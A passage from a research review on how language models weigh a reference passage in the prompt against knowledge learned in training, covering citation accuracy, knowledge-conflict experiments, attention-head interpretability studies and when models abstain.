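The follow-up questions add another difficulty because a model's earlier answers stay in the prompt, where they can act like unchecked reference passages. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first answer appeared again later in the conversation. Failure rates tended to rise from turn to turn in the subjects that required citations, but they tended to fall in programming, perhaps because the follow-up questions were narrower.

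### Search success and reading accuracy multiply

A system that searches can fail at several points. It may not find the right document, it may find it but choose a different one for the prompt, or the model may misread what it receives. If a question needs one passage, and the model can't answer it from memory, then:

chance of a correct answer = chance that the right passage reaches the prompt × chance that the model reads it correctly

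Suppose a shop has hundreds of policies. Its search system puts the right one into the prompt for 92% of questions, and the model reads that policy correctly 95% of the time. Together they answer about 87% of questions correctly (0.92 × 0.95). If a question needs three facts, each with the same independent chance of success, the figure drops to about two thirds (0.87³). This helps explain why search works so well for SimpleQA and less well for open questions about research.

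When the prompt has no useful passage, the number of wrong answers depends on how often the model guesses. In the shop example, the model misreads the policy for about 5 questions in 100 and has no useful passage for 8. If it guesses wrongly on 11% of those 8, the total is between 5 and 6 wrong answers. If it guesses wrongly on 59%, the total is about 9. These are closed-book rates, and a model may guess more or less often when given an irrelevant passage.

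Vollmer and colleagues report that their search found the right guideline section 92% of the time and missed it the other 8%, but the judge flagged only 4% of the answers. So some failed searches did not lead to a flagged answer. In those cases, the model may have known the answer, expressed uncertainty, or found enough information in the other chunks.

HalluHard's results can be split similarly, because Fan and colleagues report separately how often the reference was wrong and how often the source failed to support the claim. The table uses their figures for research questions, with the middle column calculated from the other two.

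| Model | Reference is right (%) | Source supports the claim, if the reference is right (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | 71.9 | 34 | 24.7 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, search | 93.6 | 51 | 47.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 61.4 | 26 | 16.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 93.0 | 76 | 70.4 |

With search, both models gave a correct reference for about 93% of their claims. If every reference were correct and the middle column stayed the same, Opus 4.5 would rise only from 70% to about 76%, and GPT-5.2 from 47% to about 51%. Most remaining failures come after the model has identified a real source.

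Some of these errors may have occurred because the models didn't have the full text, not because they misread it. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results. A model could therefore find the right paper, see only its title and a short extract, and fill in the rest from memory. Fan and colleagues also observed that Claude cited encyclopedias more often while GPT cited more research papers, which may account for much of the gap between them. Having the text is probably the main reason the models did so much better in the guideline study, where the program put it directly into the prompt and they never had to open anything.

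A fairer comparison would include the full text of the right paper in the prompt with each HalluHard question. If most failures disappeared, the problem would be access to the text, and developers could fix much of it with better search tools. If most remained, the models themselves would need to get better at using the text they are given.

### Errors that a passage removes and errors that it adds

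*PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes memory errors in which the model never learned a fact from those in which it learned a wrong or outdated version. For example, a model answering questions for a shop may never have learned a policy that wasn't public, or may have learned a refund period that has since changed. A passage in the prompt can correct both kinds of error, provided that the model follows the passage when it conflicts with memory.

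PRISM also tests for faults that adding a passage does not remove. Claude Opus 4.5 had an error rate of 6% on tasks testing for missing knowledge and 14% on those testing for wrong knowledge, but 20% on reasoning tasks and 16% on following instructions. The reasoning prompts contain all the necessary information, so supplying the facts does not guarantee that a model will combine them correctly. The 20% figure does not estimate how often the model misreads an ordinary document, though, because the reasoning tasks include competition mathematics as well as summarising texts and extracting facts from dialogues.

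Some errors can occur only when there is a source, and the simplest is misreading. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a model cites the SimpleQA paper for the claim that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper exists and the citation is correct, but the paper stresses that the answers should not change over time.

A model can also apply a passage to a case the passage does not address. If a refund policy allows returns of unused items within 45 days, a model might tell a customer that the same period applies to faulty ones. The answer looks faithful because the number is in the policy. Without the passage, the model might have made up a different period or said that it did not know.

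Finally, citing a source can make a claim look credible even when the source does not support it. HalluHard gives some idea of how common this is. For GPT-5.2's claims about research, search reduced wrong references from 28.1% to 6.4%, but unsupported claims with a correct reference hardly changed, going from 47.2% to 46.2% of claims. For Opus 4.5, they fell by half, from 45.4% to 22.6%.

This makes the remaining errors harder to catch. A reader who checked only whether each reference was right would catch 46% of Opus 4.5's failed claims without search, but only 24% with it. For GPT-5.2, the share falls from 37% to 12%. To find the others, the reader would have to open the source and look for the claim.

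## When models follow the passage and when they follow memory

Giving a model the shop's 45-day refund policy helps only if the model follows the policy instead of the 30-day period it remembers. Researchers usually study such conflicts by giving a model a passage with a false answer, so they can tell from the reply which source it used. Their results seem to contradict each other, since in some experiments models often kept the answer they learned in training, while in others they nearly always followed the passage.

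### Swapped names and fluent fabrications

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took questions whose answer was a name, a date or a number, each with a passage containing that answer. A program then replaced every mention of the answer with something else, usually of the same kind. One altered passage reads "The United States declared war on Taiwan on April 6, 1917". If the question is whom the US fought in the First World War, a model that answers Taiwan has followed the passage, and one that answers Germany has probably used its memory. The researchers counted only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage. They then calculated what they called the memorization ratio:

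memorization ratio = trained answers ÷ (trained answers + passage's answers)

The formula leaves out any third answer. If a model gives the trained answer 20 times in 100, the passage's answer 48 times and something else 32 times, its ratio is 20/68, or 29%.

The main model, T5, had a ratio of 29.5% on questions from its training data and only 1.5% on new questions whose answers were not in that data. On familiar answers, the ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the model grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. Longpre and colleagues had trained T5 on this type of question, so its "memory" consisted partly of answers from that recent training. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that a low ratio may mean that the model never knew the original answer. This could explain much of why the ratio was so low on new questions.

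In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) suspected that swapped names were too easy to spot. Their example is a passage in which London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument. Everything except the swapped name still describes Washington.

They therefore built their conflicts differently. They asked each model a question closed-book and had it write out the background to its answer. ChatGPT then wrote a passage from scratch supporting a different answer, for example that Jeff Dean, not Demis Hassabis, was chief scientist of Google DeepMind. The researchers discarded passages that did not clearly support their answer. They also dropped questions on which a model changed its answer after reading its own background text, since its first answer was evidently not firm. In the final test, the model chose between its closed-book answer, the passage's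 answer and "uncertain".

The models often kept their trained answer when the passage had swapped names, even though the prompt told them to use the passage, but they mostly followed the fluent passages. Xie and colleagues tested the same models on both kinds of passage, so the difference can't be due to T5 being older or trained differently. It could still have more than one cause, because the fluent passages gave reasons for their claims as well as being coherent. For example, one that says Néma is the capital of the Kingdom of France mentions a government website and a royal palace.

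Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, sums up the contrast by saying that Longpre's models ignored the passage about 47% of the time and Xie's followed it about 96% of the time. The contrast is real, but these two numbers are a poor measure of it. The 47% does not appear in Longpre and colleagues' paper, where the ratio depends heavily on the model and the questions. Jeripity Venkata also reports a 49-point gap, which subtracts the rate at which Longpre's models kept their trained answer from the rate at which Xie's followed the passage. If Longpre's models kept their trained answer 47% of the time, they followed the passage at most 53% of the time, so the gap is at least 43 points.

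### Three situations

Jeripity Venkata's explanation is that researchers had been comparing results from three different situations, or "regimes", each with its own main influence on the model:

- **The passage appears alone.** The model sees one passage and a question. The quality of the passage should matter most.
- **The model's own answer is also in play.** The model has already committed to an answer, or a second passage supports its memory. How well the model knows the fact should matter most.
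- **The task names the source.** The prompt asks for an answer from the document, or from the model's own knowledge. The instruction should decide.

On this account, Longpre and Xie both studied models shown a single passage, and their results differ because fluent passages are more convincing than swapped names. Xie and colleagues also tested the second situation. They showed ChatGPT two passages, one supporting its trained answer and one opposing it. It chose the opposing answer 56.7% of the time and the trained answer 42.7%. Models still kept their trained answer much more often than when they saw only the opposing passage, which Xie and colleagues call confirmation bias.

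Sun, Bai and Dredze found in *Task Matters* that a conflicting passage hurts performance more on tasks that rely more on knowledge. A passage with a false claim should change a model's answer to "what does this document say?" but not its answer to "what do you know?"

To test the account, Jeripity Venkata took 450 questions from PopQA, a set of trivia questions such as who directed a film or wrote a book. For each question, a program picked a wrong answer of the right type and put it in one confident sentence of the form "The director of this film is that person." Five models answered each question closed-book and then with the false sentence placed before the question. In the commitment test, the model's closed-book answer appeared in the conversation as its own earlier turn, and the user then wrote "New source disagrees", followed by the false sentence and the question again. In a smaller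 test of 100 questions, the models were told which source to use. The whole study took 9,970 model calls.

The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the false sentence. The first figures for DeepSeek and Llama are averages of three published subgroups.

| Model | Sentence alone | After committing to an answer | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
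| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 100 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 100 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 100 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 100 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 100 | 50.6 |

Commitment made every model less likely to follow the sentence, though Gemini barely changed. DeepSeek's rate dropped a lot, partly because it hedged in about a quarter of its replies in that test, giving neither answer.

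However, the comparison is flawed because only the commitment test included the words "New source disagrees", which signal a conflict and attribute the sentence to another source. That warning might have lowered the rates even without an earlier answer. Jeripity Venkata also tried a single-message version that began with "You said", followed by the model's earlier answer and then the false sentence. GPT-5.5 followed the sentence 98.2% of the time, about the same as with the sentence alone. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the commitment only counts if the model gave the answer in its own turn. But the single message also lacked the warning, so either difference could explain the result. Adding "New source disagrees" to the sentence-alone test would have been an easy way to settle this.

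The instruction had the largest effect in the study. When the prompt told models to use only the document, they followed the false sentence essentially every time. When it told them to use their own knowledge, the rate fell to between 6% and 71%. The second instruction also warned that the document might contain errors, so part of the effect may come from the warning. (Stricter and softer wordings are a subject for a later section.)

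These percentages exclude the many replies that gave neither the false answer nor the trained one. Calculated from the published subgroups, Gemini's 11.8% is 6 of 51 replies, which excludes the other 49 of its 100 replies. Claude had 34 excluded replies and GPT-5.5 had 18. Telling these three models to use their own knowledge stopped them from following the passage, but it restored the trained answer less reliably than the table suggests.

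The scoring may have contributed to this. A program looked for the answer's words in the reply but ignored words shorter than six letters, so a correct reply of "Ang Lee" would match nothing. A reply that mentions the document's answer only to reject it could also count as following the document. People reading a sample of a few hundred replies would have caught both problems.

### Well-known facts are harder to override

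Jeripity Venkata divided the questions into three equal groups by the monthly views of each subject's Wikipedia page, a rough guide to how often the subject appeared in a model's training data. After committing to an answer, Claude followed the false sentence for 95.3% of the obscure subjects and 71.7% of the popular ones. The corresponding rates were 94.6% and 71.0% for GPT-5.5, and 84.6% and 53.8% for Llama. Gemini's rates hardly differed, at 96.0% and 94.5%.

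A logistic regression gives the size of the effect without dividing the questions into groups. It works in odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 90% chance is odds of 9. GPT-5.5's coefficient was about −0.38 for each unit of the natural logarithm of page views. Ten times as many views adds ln 10, or about 2.3 units:

change in odds = e^(−0.38 × 2.303) = e^(−0.875) ≈ 0.42

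Suppose a model follows a false sentence 90% of the time, or at odds of 9 to 1, when the subject gets 1,000 views a month. For a subject with 10,000 views, the odds fall to about 3.8 to 1, a 79% chance. For a very popular subject with 100,000 views, they fall to about 1.6 to 1, so the model would still follow the false sentence 61% of the time.

The coefficients for the other models ranged from −0.38 to −0.50. Gemini's was the steepest, but it was no longer statistically significant when the analysis included replies that matched neither answer.

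Popularity may partly be a proxy for whether the model could answer correctly without the passage, and the main regression doesn't separate the two. The five models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly closed-book. In the single-message test, Llama followed the false sentence 83.0% of the time when its own answer had been wrong and 56.6% when it had been right. The distinction may not matter much to a developer, since either way the model is more likely to follow the passage when it had little basis for its own answer.

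Xie and colleagues found a similar pattern in older models. Given one passage supporting its trained answer and one contradicting it, GPT-4 kept the trained answer for about 80% of the most popular questions.

### Other things that tip the balance

The amount of detail in a passage matters more when the passage disagrees with memory. Xie and colleagues gave ChatGPT two opposing passages and cut one down to the bare answer. When they shortened the passage that contradicted its memory, the share of answers following that passage fell from 56.7% to 18.8%. When they shortened the passage that agreed with its memory, the share barely changed, apparently because a model needs little evidence for something it already has in memory.

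Agreement between passages matters too. The models Xie and colleagues tested generally gave the answer that more of the passages supported, and *Tug-of-War between Knowledge* (2024) found the same. GPT-4 was an exception, often keeping its trained answer even when twice as many passages supported a different one. Models may rarely rely on memory when given many more passages. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) also used swapped names, and according to Jeripity Venkata its models kept their trained answer less than 3.6% of the time with 50 to 100 passages.

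Facts that change over time are harder for a passage to override than facts that stay the same, even though changing facts are the ones that passages most often need to update. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, describes tests on facts that never change, facts that change with time and facts that depend on one's point of view. Altered passages influenced the models most on facts that never change. A fact's popularity predicted this influence less well than whether the fact changes over time.

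Jeripity Venkata looked for this effect by counting edits to each subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts. The number of edits had no detectable influence once the analysis accounted for popularity. This is weak evidence against Augenstein's finding, because the count covered the whole entry when only one fact in it was relevant. The director of a film also does not change, so edits to a film's entry mostly reflect editors' interest.

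A passage can also keep a model from using its memory even when the passage offers no competing answer. *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (2024) examines 200 questions about made-up entities that Llama 3.1 70B answered correctly without a passage but incorrectly with a related one in the prompt. Without the passage, the model could guess, for example, that a "dogcat" resembles dogs and cats, and rule out the wrong options. With the passage, it relied on the passage alone in 93.5% of these cases, even though the prompt instructed it to use its own knowledge as well. It even wrote that the passage lacked enough information.

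The researchers chose these 200 cases because the model had failed, so the 93.5% does not show how often a passage causes such a failure. Jeripity Venkata cites another finding from the same work that, across six models, including a passage led a model to disregard what it knew in over 60% of cases, whether or not the passage was relevant. That would mean a model that can name the director of *The Dark Knight* would often fail to do so after an unrelated paragraph about medieval poetry. Xie and colleagues also found that models gave their trained answers less often when given more irrelevant passages. These results come from models of 2024 and earlier, and Jeripity Venkata did not repeat the test on newer ones, so the 60% may be out of date.

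### A test on 31 open models

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller's *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), published four months after the three-regime account, provides a good check on that account, although they did not set out to test it. They used 31 models that anyone can download, with up to 32 billion parameters. They paired 218 countries with the capitals of other countries to make over 47,000 prompts, typically of the form "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital ...", and added smaller sets on topics such as book authors and company founders. The basic prompt gives the model a passage on its own, so under the three-regime account, the quality of the passage should matter and the popularity of the subject should not.

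The prediction about quality is well supported. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the one-sentence claim with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens, all 31 models followed it more often. The increase ranged from 1 to 57 percentage points, with a median of 19.

The prediction about popularity does not hold. In 17 of the 31 models, the trained answer was more common for countries whose names appear more often in ordinary text. Jeripity Venkata's own results contain a similar exception. With the sentence alone, Llama 4 Maverick followed it for 94.7% of obscure subjects but 72.0% of popular ones. Memory can evidently compete with a passage before the model has committed to an answer. Two of the larger models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, showed no popularity effect, but they gave the trained answer to this prompt only 0.0% and 2.1% of the time, which left almost no trained answers to compare across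 countries.

A change in the question's wording is even harder for the account to explain. Fouilhé and colleagues kept the false claim but replaced the question with an unfinished sentence, "Of course, the capital of Poland is". Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B then gave the trained answer about 95% of the time. The new wording names no source, and the model has not committed to an answer. "Of course" could hint at common knowledge and so act as an instruction to use memory, but for that explanation to work, the account would need a way to tell in advance which phrases are hints, which it currently lacks.

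Repeating a claim was enough to make some models follow it. In Pythia, a family of older research models, one extra copy of the false sentence raised the rate of following it to between 85% and 97% at every size. The copy adds no evidence, so repetition may partly explain the majority rule.

Unrelated text had no consistent effect across models. The researchers put about 128 tokens of text about plant cells between the false claim and the question. One Pythia model went from following the claim 29% of the time to 93%, as if the extra text had weakened its memory. But a small Ministral model followed the claim 39 percentage points less often and gave the trained answer more often, so irrelevant text does not always suppress recall.

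Larger models also relied on memory more, as Longpre and colleagues had found with T5. This is partly because small models have memorized less. Several of them could not name the author of any book in the test without help.

Some of the Qwen and Ministral models in this study were trained for conversation, but Fouilhé and colleagues gave every model raw text to continue, without the usual speaker markers, and read only the first ten tokens of the reply. This kept the comparison between models fair, but people do not use them this way, so the 95-point swing from two words is unlikely to carry over in full to a commercial assistant. Still, the swing shows that a rate measured with one prompt may be a poor guide to the same model's rate with another.

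### From trivia to real documents

One independent researcher ran the three-regime study for about $110, and it contains some mistakes. The discussion gives 94.6% as the rate at which GPT-5.5 follows the false sentence for popular subjects, but the results give 71.0% for popular subjects and 94.6% for obscure ones. One of the four contradictions the study tries to resolve is between Xie and colleagues and a paper it credits to Augenstein, but the reference number for that paper points to Xie and colleagues' own. These mistakes don't affect the main measurements, which are simple and easy to repeat. The measurements support a modest version of the account, that instructions matter a great deal and that a model's answer is somewhat harder to change once it has given one. The claim that each situation has a single main influence is much less secure.

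Its materials also differ greatly from a typical reference passage. Each is a single sentence, with no reasons, source or surrounding text that might expose it as false. Most of the questions are about films, books and the people who made them, and many of the subjects are obscure. A model is unlikely to have learned a particular shop's refund terms, just as it is unlikely to have learned much about an obscure subject. But it has probably learned that 30 days is a general norm for refunds, and none of these experiments tested whether a passage overrides a general norm as readily as it overrides a specific fact.

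Real documents may cause less trouble than the experiments suggest. Augenstein's group collected claims with real evidence from the web and compared them with the artificial datasets most researchers use. Conflicts with memory were rare in the real material, and models rejected passages less often than results on the artificial datasets would imply. Models relied more on passages that resembled the question and on direct, assertive ones, such as fact-checks, and were less faithful to long passages. No single feature predicted when a model would ignore its passage.

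A developer can avoid one of the risky situations by fetching the reference passage before the model's first reply, which takes little extra work. If a shop's assistant answers "30 days" from memory and fetches the policy only when the customer objects, the prompt then contains the model's own wrong answer alongside the policy. In the trivia test, Claude and GPT-5.5 were about 14 points less likely to follow a passage under roughly those conditions.

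## What happens inside the network

If the shop's policy gives 45 days and a model learned 30 in training, both numbers can influence the calculation that produces its answer. Researchers have tried to trace where each answer comes from by switching off parts of a model and measuring how its output changes. They have found parts that help carry the passage's answer and others that help recall the one learned in training, but some do either job depending on the prompt.

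### Attention heads and feed-forward layers

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a vector, and updates it layer by layer. Each layer has two main components. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. A head gives each of those tokens a weight and combines their information in proportion to the weights. A feed-forward layer then processes each token separately and adds associations learned in training. Both components add to the existing vector instead of replacing it:

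new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

After the last layer, the model converts the vector of the final token in the prompt into a probability for every possible next token. "45" gets a higher probability than "30" if the combined contributions to that vector favor it.

Studying what happens inside a network requires access to its parameters, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish for their leading models. Nearly all the work in this section therefore uses small open models, mostly with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The few exceptions include *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization* (2025), which describes switching off attention heads in Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters. The largest commercial models may work differently.

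### How "45" or "30" reaches the answer

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, gave GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, a false sentence such as "The capital of France is Rome" and then asked for the capital. They switched off components in a few neighbouring layers at a time and measured the effect on the answer's probability. Nobody has traced the refund policy in this way, but their results suggest three steps:

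1. Early feed-forward layers enrich the words in the prompt. "Refund" gains associations with shops and returns, which may include 30 days.
2. In the middle layers, attention heads carry what the question asks about to the final token.
3. In later layers, some heads copy "45" from the policy to the final token, while others extract "30" from the associations attached to "refund".

The passage itself can make a memorized answer more likely. When GPT-2 XL answered Paris, blocking the final token's attention to "Rome" made Paris more likely, as expected. But blocking its attention to "France" in the false sentence made Paris less likely. The policy's mention of refunds could likewise make "30" more likely.

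The route also changed when the prompt contained two sentences, one naming Paris and one naming Rome. GPT-2 XL then copied "Paris" from the first sentence instead of extracting it from "France". If the shop's page also mentioned an old 30-day limit, a model could copy that number in the same way.

Fouilhé and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts the vector at an intermediate layer into token probabilities as if it were the last layer. In every model family they tested, the passage's answer and the answer learned in training separated clearly only in the second half of the network.

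Finding the right place in a long document depends on a small number of attention heads. *HeadMem* (2026) identifies 16 heads out of 1,024 in a Llama model that match words in the question to the same words in the document. Switching them off cut the model's score on a retrieval test from 82.5 to 54.4. The test had only 20 examples, but a similar experiment on Qwen2.5 included a control. Switching off that model's own 16 matching heads cut its score from 71.5 to 44.1, while switching off 16 random heads cut it to a median of 64.2.

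These heads missed evidence that shared no words with the question. "How long do I have to claim a refund?" shares several words with the policy, but "When must I send it back?" shares almost none, so other heads would have to find the answer. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the original test for "retrieval heads" counts only exact copying. That test could miss heads that help paraphrase an answer, such as by turning "45 days" into "about six weeks".

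### Context heads and memory heads

Jin and colleagues named the attention heads that help produce the passage's answer "context heads" and those that help produce the answer learned in training "memory heads". The model therefore uses attention both to read the passage and to retrieve what it learned in training.

To find these heads, the researchers ran the model on a normal prompt, then on the same prompt with the passage's answer replaced by a placeholder. They then repeated the normal run, but replaced one head's output with its output from the placeholder run. If this made "Rome" much less likely relative to "Paris", the head had helped carry "Rome". They found the memory heads with a similar procedure.

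Removing attention heads that favored one source made models much more likely to answer from the other. Across eight models, removing heads that favored memory raised the share of answers about capitals that followed the passage from 50.3% to 88.8%. Removing heads that favored the passage raised the share that matched the models' training from 49.7% to 93.7%. Removing heads chosen using questions about capitals also worked for questions about countries' official languages. Jin and colleagues did not test whether removing the heads damaged the models' other abilities.

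Li, Chen and Tong (2025) found in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* that a head's role can depend on how the passage is written. They tested Gemma, a small Google model, with false one-sentence claims about capitals and with fluent paragraphs supporting the same kind of claim. The table shows how the probability of the passage's answer changed when they removed each of four influential heads.

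| Head removed | Change with one sentence (points) | Change with a fluent paragraph (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +18 | +4 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +16 | +8 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +13 | −17 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +11 | −13 |

Removing either of the last two heads helped the passage's answer in one case and hurt it in the other. Li and colleagues call all four "context heads", but Jin and colleagues would call a head whose removal helps the passage's answer a "memory head".

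Helpful changes can also partly cancel each other out. When Li and colleagues tried to restore the trained answer against a fluent paragraph, removing the single best head raised the answer's probability from 3% to 12%. Removing the best three heads raised it to 24%, but removing ten raised it only to 14%.

They explain this with a two-layer model simple enough to analyse mathematically. Its second layer has one head, which can both copy from the passage and recall a fact:

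strength of the passage's answer = e^(C₁) × C₃

strength of the trained answer = e^(C₂) × C₄

C₁ and C₂ set how much attention the head gives to the passage's answer and to the subject of the question. C₃ and C₄ set how strongly it converts each into an output. If C₁ is 2, C₂ is 1, C₃ is 1 and C₄ is 2, the strengths are about 7.4 for the passage's answer and 5.4 for the subject, so the head favors the passage's answer.

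The head in the first layer marks which word the head in the second layer should copy. Removing the first head stops the copying, and the second head instead outputs the answer learned in training. Labelling both as context heads and removing both would eliminate the trained answer as well.

Li and colleagues' remedy runs the model twice for every answer. They first choose attention heads that have the same effect for every type of passage. The first run records those heads' outputs, and the second adds scaled copies of them, so changing one head doesn't affect the outputs recorded from the others. Average accuracy on five tests of whether the model follows the prompt's text rose from 34.9% to 66.6% for Llama 2 7B and from 43.4% to 66.8% for Llama 3 8B. With instructions alone, it was 39.5% and 46.9%, respectively.

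The two studies also report different results for the unmodified Llama 2 7B. When given a longer false passage about a capital, the model gave the answer it had learned in training 95.5% of the time in Jin and colleagues' test and 0.0% of the time in Li and colleagues'. The tests used different passages and forms of question, so the gap is another reason to doubt that a fix developed on one template will work on a different one.

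### ReDeEP's account of unfaithful answers

Answers about capitals are one or two words long, but a real answer may contain many claims. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) studied longer answers from Llama 2 7B, using a collection in which people had marked the unfaithful ones. According to the paper, the model often attends to the right part of the passage but fails to carry that information through to the answer, while later feed-forward layers add too much stored knowledge.

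They measured each half of this account with its own score:

- **The external context score** is meant to measure use of the passage. For each head, it takes the passage tokens that received the most attention and compares their final-layer vectors with that of the token the model is generating. The more similar they are, the higher the score.
- **The parametric knowledge score** is meant to measure use of memory. It applies the logit lens before and after a feed-forward layer and calculates how much the predicted next token changed.

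The external context score was higher for faithful answers in 1,006 of the model's 1,024 heads. The parametric knowledge score was higher for unfaithful answers, especially in the later layers. GPT-4o judged that attention had pointed to the relevant part of the document in 77.5% of the unfaithful answers. Sun and colleagues conclude that most failures happen after the model has attended to the right text.

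The researchers then tested whether these components cause errors. They replaced the attention scores of 32 copying heads with random noise and, separately, multiplied the output of five later feed-forward layers by ten. Each change made faithful answers less likely and had a larger effect than the same change to nearby heads or layers, so these components matter for producing faithful text. But a tenfold increase is far outside normal operation, so the test does not show that ordinary errors start in these components.

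The scores can help find unfaithful answers. Researchers usually rate such detectors by AUC (area under the curve), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen unfaithful answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen faithful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. ReDeEP's best versions scored between 0.75 and 0.82 on three Llama models, only 0.02 to 0.04 above the best alternative for each.

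It is less certain that the scores measure what their names suggest. *LUMINA* (2025) points out that studies of this type showed a correlation with errors but did not check that the scores reflect use of the passage and of memory. The figure of 1,006 heads adds to this doubt, because it is unlikely that the function of nearly every head is to copy from the passage. The score compares final-layer vectors, so it may simply be high whenever the answer resembles the passage. Attention is also weak evidence of use, as *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues, so some of the 77.5% may be cases in which a head attended to the right text but copied nothing useful.

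Other results conflict with the claim about feed-forward layers. Jin and colleagues found that switching off the late layers had little or no effect on answers about capitals. Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026), in *FACTUM*, found that feed-forward outputs were larger when citations were correct than when they were wrong. They studied two Llama models as each wrote a source number in a long report based on up to 15 documents. When the citation was correct, attention and feed-forward outputs tended to point in similar directions in the 3-billion-parameter model, but to contribute unrelated information in the 8-billion-parameter model.

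A wrong citation is a different error from an unsupported claim, because the claim may still be true and appear in another document. Dassen and colleagues also measured the size of the feed-forward output, not its effect on the predicted word. So both studies could be right about their own tasks, but a large feed-forward output does not reliably show that the model is failing to use the passage.

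### The attribution blind spot

An answer that matches the passage may still come from memory. Suppose the shop's policy was on its website when a model's developer collected training data. The model could answer "45 days" without using the copy in the prompt, and its output would look the same. The difference would matter if the shop changed the limit to 60 days and the model still answered 45.

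Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, looked for signs of this inside the network. They ran each model with and without a passage and compared the vectors at the last token. For each of 10 to 23 layers, they calculated:

shift = (vector with the passage − vector without it) · chosen direction

The dot means that the measurement covers only how far the vector moved in one direction, chosen because the vectors varied most along it. A simple classifier then used these shifts to predict whether the passage had been in the model's training data.

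Across nine variants of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, the classifier's AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95. The best of the simpler methods for each model scored between 0.55 and 0.60. Those methods measure how predictable the passage is to the model, since text from training should be more predictable. Matching the topics of the two groups of passages changed the AUC by no more than 0.06 in the three models Yu and colleagues checked.

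Yu and colleagues stress that the classifier does not prove where any single answer came from. A model trained on a passage may still use the copy in the prompt, and a model that was not trained on it may have learned the same facts from other text. The AUC measures how well the classifier detects likely exposure in training, and exposure only makes it possible that the model answered from memory.

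Even that result is open to question, because the models had probably trained on many of the "unseen" passages. The "seen" passages came from Wikipedia before March 2017 and the "unseen" ones from after February 2018, but the models came out in 2024. The classifier may therefore have detected the articles' age or some other difference between the groups. It reached an AUC of 0.84 to 0.97 on a separate set of books, but only 0.48 to 0.55 on another set of Wikipedia texts. Yu and colleagues attribute that failure to the seen and unseen texts having different origins, though this would normally make two groups easier to tell apart.

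A developer without access to the network can still change "45" to "52" in the passage and ask again, as in the experiments on conflicts. But an answer of 52 would show only that the model can follow the policy, since its original answer could still have come from memory.

### Why a model answers when the passage does not

A model may also have no good answer from either source. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters choose between answering and abstaining. Two of their three question sets came with passages. In one, the passage looked relevant but did not contain the answer, and in the other, the researchers had removed a necessary document. The third set contained questions about things nobody knows.

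They measured the choice just before the model produced its first token:

margin = score of the likeliest answering token − score of the likeliest abstaining token

The abstaining tokens are 17 openings such as "Unfortunately" and "Unclear", and every other token counts as answering. A positive margin means the model is about to answer. The sign of the margin matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases.

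The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models had some internal information that an answer was missing. It separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUC of 0.81. But it was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

To find the components responsible, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each attention head and feed-forward layer. They trained the gates to make the margin separate the two kinds of question, while pushing all of them open in one run and closed in another. The components whose gates resisted the push made up a median of 5.2% of the network. Those that favored answering tended to come earlier than those that favored abstaining, whose effect was often too weak to reverse the choice.

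Moderately strengthening the abstaining components cut wrong attempts at unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised needless abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even multiplying their output by 1,000 did not eliminate the wrong attempts. The two groups are not simple opposites. Removing the components that favored answering also made models answer more often, apparently because those components help distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

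Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small classifier on these components' outputs to decide when the model should abstain. The classifier raised the share of correct decisions from 69.2% to 81.4%. Most of the gain came from answerable questions, where needless abstentions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. Attempts to answer unanswerable questions fell only from about 30% to 25%, assuming the test had equal numbers of both kinds of question, which fits the published averages.

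This suggests that when a passage lacks the answer, the model sometimes fails even though it has detected the gap. Using that information better could prevent some of these failures, but the study did not test whether a template's wording can do this. The study's measure would also need adjusting for the refund template, because the fixed reply, "The policy does not cover this", begins with "The", which the main version of the margin counts as the start of an answer.

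## How instructions, order and length in the template change the result

Most developers cannot adjust attention heads, but they can change the words around the passage. Telling the model which source takes priority has a large, well-measured effect, and the form of the answer also matters. There is much less evidence on where to put the question, how to label the passage and how much text to include.

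### Strict and soft source-priority instructions

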